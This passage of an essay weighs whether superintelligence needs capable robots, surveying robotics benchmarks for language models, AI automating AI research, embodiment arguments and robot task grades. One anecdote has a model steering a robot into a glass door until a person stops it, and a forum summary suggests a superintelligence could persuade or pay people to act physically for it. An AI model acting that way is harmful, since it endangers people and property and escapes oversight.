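A combined score covering everything except steering a walking controller rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models improved most consistently when a ready-made controller handled the movements. When they controlled the robot directly, they reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older models did, but they rarely finished the task. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether by commanding the motors, writing a controller or training one.

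The supervision test helps separate general ability from the controller's skill. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), proposed each arm movement, and a language model accepted, edited or replaced it. On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, every language model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did on its own. The best supervisors kept most of MolmoAct's performance, while older ones lost most of it. More intelligent models were not reliably better supervisors. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often and did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

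The team then set three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Some language models did better, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of its attempts. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a general-purpose model added an ability that the robot model lacked, on tasks outside the robot model's training.

Two further results suggest that part of the improvement came from general abilities. When the researchers replaced the camera images with written descriptions of the scene, older Claude models did better, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently used spatial details in the images that the descriptions left out. On the simple devices, most models did about equally poorly on their first attempt, but the newer ones then did better than the others by learning more from their failures.

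This learning was limited, which matters because Binder's argument depends on it. Most models did no worse when the researchers deleted most of their record of a task, so they were probably using only the last few steps. After a few practice runs, they learned to plan a route through an L-shaped hallway, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded on a harder course, even after twenty practice runs. BuilderBench, a benchmark in which agents must work out how to build structures from blocks, gave similar results. According to Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, agents based on models such as GPT 5.2 failed the hard tasks because they rarely formed new hypotheses and tried them out, as a person learning to drive an excavator does constantly.

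The models also had trouble tracking where the robot was. Telling them which way it faced improved navigation in every configuration. On a real four-legged robot, none of them completed a lap of the office hallways, because they missed turns or proceeded as if they had already turned. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, detected its target table reflected in a glass door and steered the robot at the door until someone stopped it.

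### Programming a robot dog

Another Anthropic experiment shows much faster progress, though mainly on the software side of robotics. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compares two rounds of work with an off-the-shelf robot dog. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees who were not roboticists tried to connect to the robot's camera and laser sensor, write a program to control it, track its path, detect a beach ball and have the robot fetch the ball autonomously. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

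In the second round, which Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the same four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. The model needed about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

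Most of this was programming, however, which Claude was already good at. None of the tasks required it to develop a controller for the legs. When Opus 4.7 had to move the ball precisely, it could walk the robot round behind the ball but could not knock it back to the start. People steering by hand could do this after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and adjust the next nudge. No volunteer managed to write a program that did it, but a more experienced roboticist on the research team did, so the robot could do the job.

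Project Fetch qualifies ameliakmichael's point that coding agents have done little for robotics, because it shows that these agents can greatly reduce the time a beginner needs to get a robot running. An expert would not have spent three hours connecting sensors, so research groups may have gained much less than beginners.

### Astra and its successors

Until September 2026, it was reasonable to think that language models were useful in robotics mainly for planning and programming. In 2022, for example, Google's SayCan system used one to break a request to clean up a spill into steps such as finding a rag, and other software carried out each step. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that producing the movements turned out to be the greater obstacle. In 2023, Google researchers created RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), by further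 training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, could specify the exact positions a gripper should move to. Williams reports that it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. In one popular demonstration, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and its fifth attempt was remarkably good.

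Robocurve, a startup founded in 2026 to test AI on real robots, provides better evidence than demonstrations. It first found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with real arms, sometimes better than the robot model MolmoAct2, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. In a later test, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to a Chinese technology article, 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra chose where the gripper should go, and a standard calculation called inverse kinematics found the joint angles needed to put it there. Dropping a block in a bowl mostly takes accurate vision and positioning, while fitting a puzzle piece also requires the robot to respond to contact and control its force.

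Inverse kinematics is ordinary geometry and contains no knowledge of how to pick things up, so Astra was doing more than directing robot skills that others had built. A test by the data company Toloka supports this. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that when Astra steered a real two-armed robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When Astra instead chose from a menu of predefined motions using written descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at a simpler test. The two methods differed in both what Astra could see and what it could command, so the results do not show which mattered more.

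Earlier models depended much more on what people built for them. In April 2026, The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* described CaP-X, a test by Nvidia and several universities in which twelve frontier models wrote programs to control robots. In a single attempt, no model wrote programs as reliable as those written by people, and even the best models failed without building blocks from human engineers. More computation and a better agent framework closed the gap. Consistent with this, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) applied an unmodified software engineering framework to manipulation. An agent that debugs code by running it, looking at the result and trying again can handle a missed grasp in much the same way.

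By October, changing the model could be enough to raise a robotic system's benchmark scores. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, said his team put Astra into its existing framework on the day of release and raised its scores to about 99% on all its benchmarks overnight. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), which reports this, also notes that precise work and coordination between two arms remained difficult.

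Both have since improved. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which models control two real robot arms and attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts. A 41% success rate is too low to be useful in a factory, but XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon.

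Models are also doing better with humanoids, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that no model could get to stand up in the Anthropic study. The two studies used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5 points.

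The models' results do not match what people find easy or hard. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation scene, and most could usually play a melody on a toy piano. GPT-6.2 Astra also fitted a part onto a cart every time. But Artificial Analysis found that all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. The models can learn from brief practice, as Binder's argument requires, but they have not yet learned to do some ordinary chores reliably.

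Supervision has become more useful too. In the Anthropic study, language models mostly hindered MolmoAct on familiar tasks. But in a test of tasks that require memory, such as finding an object after it has been hidden, GPT-6 Astra supplied the memory and chose each intermediate goal, π0.5 carried out the movements, and a small model checked whether each goal was complete. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) reports that the combination succeeded in 79% of attempts, almost 35 percentage points more than the best published system without privileged information about the task.

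### The speed gap

Better judgement does not solve the problem of speed. Berman and colleagues give a rate of 83 Hz for controlling a legged robot, which is 200 to 400 times the rate at which the language models they tested could act without extended reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 reasoned at length, a typical turn took 15 to 60 seconds, so the required rate was 1,200 to 5,000 times the model's. Astra has not closed this gap, and an attempt described by 机器之心 to have it control a walking four-legged robot at 50 Hz lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up.

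Larger models tend to be slower, so greater capability can make this worse. The biggest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued one to three commands a second. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not take over all of robotics because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so a robot using it would need a smaller model for when its internet connection failed. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought a single large model might eventually both reason and control movement well.

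Supervision largely avoids the problem. In the memory test, Astra was called on fewer than four times per attempt, or about once every 22 seconds, while π0.5 kept responding to new images. But if developers must train fast controllers such as π0.5 on robot data, part of the old bottleneck remains. Frontier models could remove that part too by training the controllers themselves, but in the Anthropic study they could not train one that got a humanoid to its feet.

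The time and money a robot needs to complete a task depend heavily on how reliable its model is. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. A single attempt takes about 3 minutes and $12, so a model that nearly always succeeded would need about a tenth of the time and money per completed task, even with no improvement in computing. Playground, which evaluates robot models, calculates that language models would complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year if the pace since September continued, or about a quarter of them at the slower pace of the past two years. Three minutes may be acceptable for putting away a cup, but greater reliability alone would not make a model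 fast enough for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling object.

### Transfer or training for robots

The simplest evidence for carry-over is that models that program better are usually better with robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding scores and their ratings on robot benchmarks. Some correlation is expected because these models control robots by writing code. Developers also tend to improve many abilities at once, so the correlation doesn't prove that one skill produced the other. It does show that, for most of these models, robot skill did not have to be developed separately.

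The best new models no longer fit this pattern. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which makes its odds about nine times higher than expected. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above, which makes its odds about three times higher. Accounting for general intelligence scores hardly changes these gaps. By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached an average coding percentile of 84, up from its predecessor's 64, but gained only 70 points with robots.

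Playground believes that AI developers have started to fine-tune their models specifically for robots. The public results cannot confirm this, but it would be a natural step for OpenAI, which plans to build a humanoid. If Playground is right, the latest gains come partly from giving a general-purpose model ordinary robot training. That would make them weaker evidence for Binder's argument than they appear, although they would still show that robots can improve quickly.

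The models could also have improved at something that coding and intelligence tests measure badly, such as understanding objects in three dimensions. Epoch AI has a test in which models look for assembly mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% with GPT-6 Astra, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). OpenAI also promoted that model's ability to make 3D computer designs. This spatial skill would count as carry-over, since it is useful for both remote work and robots. But the furniture score is for GPT-6 Astra, the September model, so it can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did so much better in November.

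The gains up to September therefore look like a mixture of real transfer and better use of existing controllers. In the Anthropic study, better controllers accounted for most of what the models could accomplish, while better vision and adaptation helped a little. Transfer mattered more with Astra, because a general-purpose model could guide a gripper to the right place itself. Training for robots may explain much of the sharp rise since then, but only the developers know how much it contributed.

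General intelligence carries over best to recognising what a task requires, finding objects, planning and positioning a hand, and least to balance and work that depends on force. This may be changing. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading model's odds of success on them have risen 21-fold since. The clearest test of Binder's argument would be whether a frontier model could learn to seat the puzzle piece even though its developer had demonstrably left robot data out of its training.

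## Whether superintelligence could arrive before capable robots

Superintelligence could arrive before capable robots even if better general-purpose models did nothing more for robotics. Bostrom defines superintelligence in terms of cognitive performance, and AI research is almost entirely cognitive work. A researcher reads, has ideas, writes code, runs experiments on computers and interprets the results. An AI that did all this well could design a better AI, which could design a better one still, while robots remained unable to load a washing machine reliably.

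### How AI could improve itself without hands

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how researchers turn an idea into a better model. They design an improvement, write tests to judge models and build software that tries the idea at scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to the training run for a main model. Failure at any step can hold up the rest. If AI takes over these steps, each new model can do the next round of research faster or better than the model before it, which is called recursive self-improvement.

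The loop speeds up only if the gains from each round outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A simple model makes this precise. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose that each time R doubles, the rate at which AI can do research on a fixed set of chips doubles r times. If AI does all the research, then, in suitable units:

dR/dt = Rʳ

If r is 1.5, each doubling of R takes about 71% as long as the one before, so a 12-month doubling is followed by one of 8.5 months and then one of 6. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from the past rate of algorithmic progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means r is above 1. They think this could happen without any additional chips.

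The model leaves out the time and computing power that experiments take. Researchers often have to train an AI model to learn whether an idea works. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months and that many experiments need a lot of computation, but they think a laboratory could get around this by, for example, testing ideas on small models or improving an existing model instead of starting again. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson concludes there is a good chance that a shortage of computing power would slow the loop only in its late stages. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that other experts expect this shortage, or the difficulty of finding new algorithms, to prevent an explosive speed-up.

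An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra-class models, and the number of chips allocated to them in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto about 85% of the freed chips, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments to run.

Chips also need factories, electricity, cooling and maintenance. People provide these today using specialised machines, so the loop needs a great deal of physical labour but not capable robots. A lack of capable robots would become a bottleneck if further progress needed more chips and power stations than human workers could build. That might limit how far AI could improve, but it would not stop the loop from starting.

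AI research doesn't require laboratory experiments, but an intellect that exceeds people in virtually all domains would have to be good at biology and chemistry, where nobody can deduce every answer from what is already known. For example, whether a new compound damages the liver may depend on facts that no one has measured. A superintelligence could be better than any scientist at choosing and interpreting experiments and still have to wait for technicians or automated equipment to carry them out. The wait would slow its discoveries, but it would not make the superintelligence less intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

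### Mathematics without a body

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converted the solar system into computing hardware to do it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recalls this scenario because the hypothesis has now been proved without such a conversion. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

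The pace of AI progress in mathematics surprised experts. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that an internal version of Astra produced on ten problems, in fields from geometry to cryptography. The main question in each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade.

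These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that advanced abstract reasoning requires a body. Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The system that helped find the proof had never stacked a block or walked across a room. The human help it had was mathematical judgement, which is also cognitive. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose where to look, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with an important suggestion near the end.

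It is less clear how far this ability extends. Mathematicians can find mistakes at their desks, whereas an engineer may not discover one until the bridge starts to sway. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts a day after publishing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others the same day. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. In his podcast with Barnett, Erdil says that even if scientific progress needs mathematics, it probably has hundreds of other bottlenecks, so automating mathematics alone would not produce a flood of inventions.

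### How much AI research AI does

The companies' own measurements are more direct evidence about the feedback loop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures OpenAI released in November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds a measure from Anthropic.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 | Source |
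|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic's AI research and development work led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | The Rundown AI |

The OpenAI percentages apply only to tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so success rates would rise if researchers got better at choosing suitable tasks, even if the agents stayed the same. Completing 46% of these tasks also doesn't mean doing 46% of the research. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision,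 and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind this figure.

People also kept the most important decisions. In September, OpenAI said that its researchers still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. In the preceding six months, more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. This may be changing. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

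The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic to find out whether all this activity makes AI improve faster. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

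The feedback loop therefore seems to have started, though people still direct it. Researchers complain about the agents' judgement and could use more chips, but a lack of robots doesn't seem to be slowing either company.

### The case for starting with the physical world

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, argued that intelligence has to be grounded in perception and action. He thought that researchers who gave a program symbols for "chair" and "banana" had already done the hard part themselves by deciding what in the world mattered. Brooks preferred to build complete robots that could cope with real surroundings, starting with simple behaviours and adding more complex ones on top. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should keep sensing the world instead of maintaining a detailed description of it.

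Herbert, a robot from Brooks's group, wandered around the laboratory collecting drinks cans. It had no central plan for grasping them. Its arm moved until the fingers were on either side of a can, and the hand closed when the can interrupted an infrared beam between them. Like Moravec, Brooks noted that sensing and moving took most of evolutionary history to develop. But he drew a stronger conclusion, that reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a machine could sense and move, and that a machine without these abilities would have nothing solid to reason about.

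Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models (systems that predict how a situation will change and how an action will affect it). According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), LeCun accepts that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but says that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

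LeCun supports this with a calculation about data, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

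Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has already seen as much data as the largest language models are trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped bring about the 2012 breakthrough in object recognition, also wants AI to learn from more than words. In a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, she argued that human thought is built on spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and imagine how things are arranged and move. One of her examples is the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out partly by fitting together physical models of its parts. Her company, World Labs, develops models that generate three-dimensional environments and keep them consistent as a user moves around.

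People who discuss AI risk on internet forums argue about how much power a superintelligence would have without robots. Many expect it to persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. Sceptics reply that a system too clumsy to handle objects probably lacks the spatial sense to design them, or to foresee what will happen when people follow its instructions. Some add that robots need to be extremely reliable because their mistakes break things, so the lack of good robots may be a sign that AI systems are generally unreliable, which is easier to overlook in a chatbot.

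### What people with little movement can learn

These arguments combine three possible requirements. An AI might need its own body to learn, it might need only data about the physical world, or it might need capable robots to be in use already. Brooks comes closest to claiming the first. He was right that programs working with hand-written symbols would not acquire common sense, but he did not foresee that a network could learn to reason from an enormous amount of text. His defenders can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so language models learn from those people's experience. That is a reasonable explanation of why the models work, but if a machine can learn from the experience of others, it does not need a body of its own.

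People seem able to develop normal intelligence even if they have hardly been able to move since infancy. Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but usually leaves thinking unaffected. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease, some of whom had never walked, and found that they were on average at least as intelligent as their siblings and unrelated healthy children. Severe cerebral palsy is a less clear test, because the brain injury that impairs movement can also impair thinking. Even so, the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who could neither speak nor control his limbs from birth, won a major British literary prize in 1988 for a book he had typed with a pointer attached to his head.

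People also don't need to handle things themselves to understand how others handle them. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that five people born with missing or severely shortened arms could recognise, predict and remember arm and hand movements as well as other people could.

In an older experiment on kittens, however, seeing alone was not enough to connect vision with movement. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things, but only one controlled what it saw. Afterward, the kittens that had walked judged depth normally. Those that had ridden did not stretch out their paws when approaching a surface or avoid an apparent drop, although they recovered after a few days of moving freely.

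The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A child with spinal muscular atrophy can usually still move their eyes, ask for things and see how people respond, so they are not passive in the way the kittens were. Learning may require acting and seeing the results, but this can happen without hands. A software agent does this when it runs a program and reads the error message, and the feedback it gets from a proof checker is as definite as feedback from a physical object.

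These cases show that a learner can become intelligent without personally practising grasping and walking. They don't prove that a machine can do without everything a body provides. Human brains evolved in moving animals, and if Zador is right about how much wiring the genome specifies, a child who can't move still starts with circuits shaped by millions of years of movement. An AI, however, doesn't have to develop the way a child does.

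### Whether video and simulation are enough

LeCun's calculation is about data, so an AI could meet his objection without a body. It also exaggerates how much vision contributes. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes through the optic nerves but learns almost nothing. People blind from birth receive no visual data and still develop ordinary human intelligence. Their example shows that counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a learner needs, but not that text is sufficient, since they learn about space through touch and movement.

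His conclusion also applies less and less to the systems that companies build. Frontier models now learn from images as well as text, and an AI company could add far more video if it decided that its models lacked physical understanding. In 2025, LeCun's former team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. The model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. It gained nearly all of its physical knowledge from this video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

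Simulation also lets AI systems act. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models lack the creative leaps of human geniuses. According to IT之家, he proposes letting AI systems run embodied simulations in virtual environments so that they develop physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. If this works, developers could generate the missing experience on computers and produce more of it without building robots.

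Both sources have gaps. A video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they twisted, and simulators still reproduce friction and contact poorly. These gaps matter a great deal for training a robot's fingers, but less for an intellect that has to know that a jar will break if it falls, or to calculate how thick the glass should be. Factory sensors, telescopes and gene sequencers can fill some of the gaps, because they already record more physical data than any person could read. Where nobody has recorded the relevant facts, a person or machine has to run an experiment, but that doesn't require a robot with general dexterity.

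### Clumsy hands and spatial sense

Poor motor skill, which is used in the forum argument as evidence of a poor spatial sense, can have other causes. A robot may respond too slowly or be unable to feel its grip slipping. GPT-6 Astra could spot most assembly mistakes in photographs of furniture but usually failed to fit a puzzle piece into its slot, a task that depends on contact and force. Good movement does not imply a good spatial sense either, since Herbert could collect cans but could not design them.

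The argument is stronger against current models than against a future superintelligence. Frontier models still miscount clearly visible objects, and in the Anthropic tests they lost track of which way a robot was facing. A system that made such errors while designing a factory would make expensive mistakes. But human engineers also have unreliable intuitions about stress and heat, and they rely on measurements, design software and calculations. An AI can use the same tools. These tools help least where the physics is hard to model, such as how a worn seal leaks. In those cases, an AI would need to test its designs or ask someone with experience.

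A system that remained bad at this kind of reasoning would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because predicting and designing physical things is a large part of human cognition. Superintelligence therefore probably requires a much better understanding of the physical world than today's models have, and text alone may not provide it. That version of the prerequisite claim still stands, but the claim that capable robots must come first is much weaker. On LeCun's own account, capable robots also depend on better world models, so they would be a result of this understanding rather than a condition for it.

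Designing a training method takes little knowledge of how physical objects behave, so an AI could become better than people at AI research while its spatial sense was still poor. This could speed up the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the AI could then work on world models as another research problem.

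## How far robots lag behind people, task by task

Even if superintelligence does not require capable robots, its effects on the physical world will depend on how good robots are when it arrives. Robots' abilities now vary enormously by task. Some unload boxes from containers apparently faster than a person, while none has assembled a piece of flat-pack furniture. In their February 2026 survey, Rivière and Denain compared robots on 14 tasks: five industrial, six household and three in navigation. For each task they assessed whichever autonomous robot did it best, whatever its shape. Requiring autonomy excluded most of the robots now in factories, which repeat scripted movements or have a person controlling them. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks not in the training data.

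They gave each task one of five grades. The lowest, "early research stage", means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in lab" means they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting. In a pilot deployment, robots do real work on a limited scale. In a production deployment, they have proved their commercial value. Two of the 14 tasks reached production and two reached the pilot stage. Three were validated in a lab, five had significant limits in the lab and two were at the early research stage. The table shows ten of the 14 tasks.

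| Task | Grade | Best results | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and move mixed goods in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% success | Close to a person's |
| Take a person across a large building | Pilot | In use at an airport, but no robot does the whole task | Comparable indoor robots reach about 4 km/h |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Mostly 5 to 20 times slower than a person |
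| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | About 4 times slower |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try | Slow; companies speed up the videos by as much as 10 times |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | 83% for threading shoelaces | 3 to 5 times slower |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% for rigid plugs in easily reached sockets; no attempt at the full task | 27 seconds per plug |
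| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Separate parts of the job only | From 40% slower to more than 4 times slower |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | A sandwich, an omelette, grilled meat | 2.5 times slower for the sandwich |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | The robot positions planks and a person does the screwing | No figure |

Robots do best when people have arranged the work to suit the robot. Vulcan, a robot arm in Amazon's warehouses, works in an area closed to people, can barely move from its spot and calls for help with the rare item it cannot handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that arms like this succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. An arm that made 10,000 picks a day would need help 100 times at a 99% success rate and 10 times at 99.9%.

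Slowness is less of an obstacle than it looks in the table. A robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot that takes half an hour to fold the washing still saves its owner the trouble. Price may not be the main obstacle either. Rivière and Denain expect a large market for a $20,000 robot that can fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability. A cleaning visit in the US costs $175 on average, so a robot that replaced weekly visits would pay for itself in about two years. The company 1X already sells a humanoid, Neo, for $20,000, but the robot did not appear to be working autonomously when 1X demonstrated it watering plants.

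### What robots can see

Object recognition works well enough for commercial use in familiar settings. Vulcan can handle books, bottles and a bag of sweets, adjusting its grip to each. In Figure AI's package-sorting demonstration, a humanoid distinguished plastic mailers from cardboard boxes. It handled the boxes quickly and roughly but moved the mailers more gently, flattening them so that a scanner could read the barcodes. Both robots work with a limited range of objects against a background that hardly changes. Homes are less predictable, and Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that lighting that doesn't trouble people can be difficult for robots.

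Tests of general-purpose models show which parts of vision remain weak. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, in groups of four similar ones. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. But on average, they answered all four questions correctly on every attempt in only 86% of the groups.

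Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, and the best models made few errors. The researchers had also built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, a robot looks at its surroundings hundreds of times during a chore, so occasional mistakes matter, though it also gets many chances to notice them, unlike a model answering a single question.

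The gap is much wider when a model has to judge what could happen in a scene. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 25 models on 522 questions about what photographs and videos imply, such as whether a car would fit between two others. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly and did no better on questions about physical objects and space. More than half of the models' errors in judging whether something was possible or within reach came from mistakes about size or fit. The models produced an average of about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question, while people could answer at a glance.

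*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from Elorian, one of the companies behind the test, gives an example of a problem that any household robot would face. A photograph shows a long library shelf, and the question is whether two more books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got this wrong in all three attempts. All three models also answered that the chains on a horse-drawn plough were slack when they were taut.

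Some visual skills are stronger. On the difficult questions collected by Su and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% at telling similar things apart when it had three tries at each question, three times its score for counting. The tests also use fixed images, whereas a robot can move its camera, measure distances with other sensors or push a book to see whether it slides in. The tests are better evidence about whether a general-purpose model could decide what a robot should do than about whether a specialised robot model can guide a hand to a cup.

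### Corridors, lifts and doors

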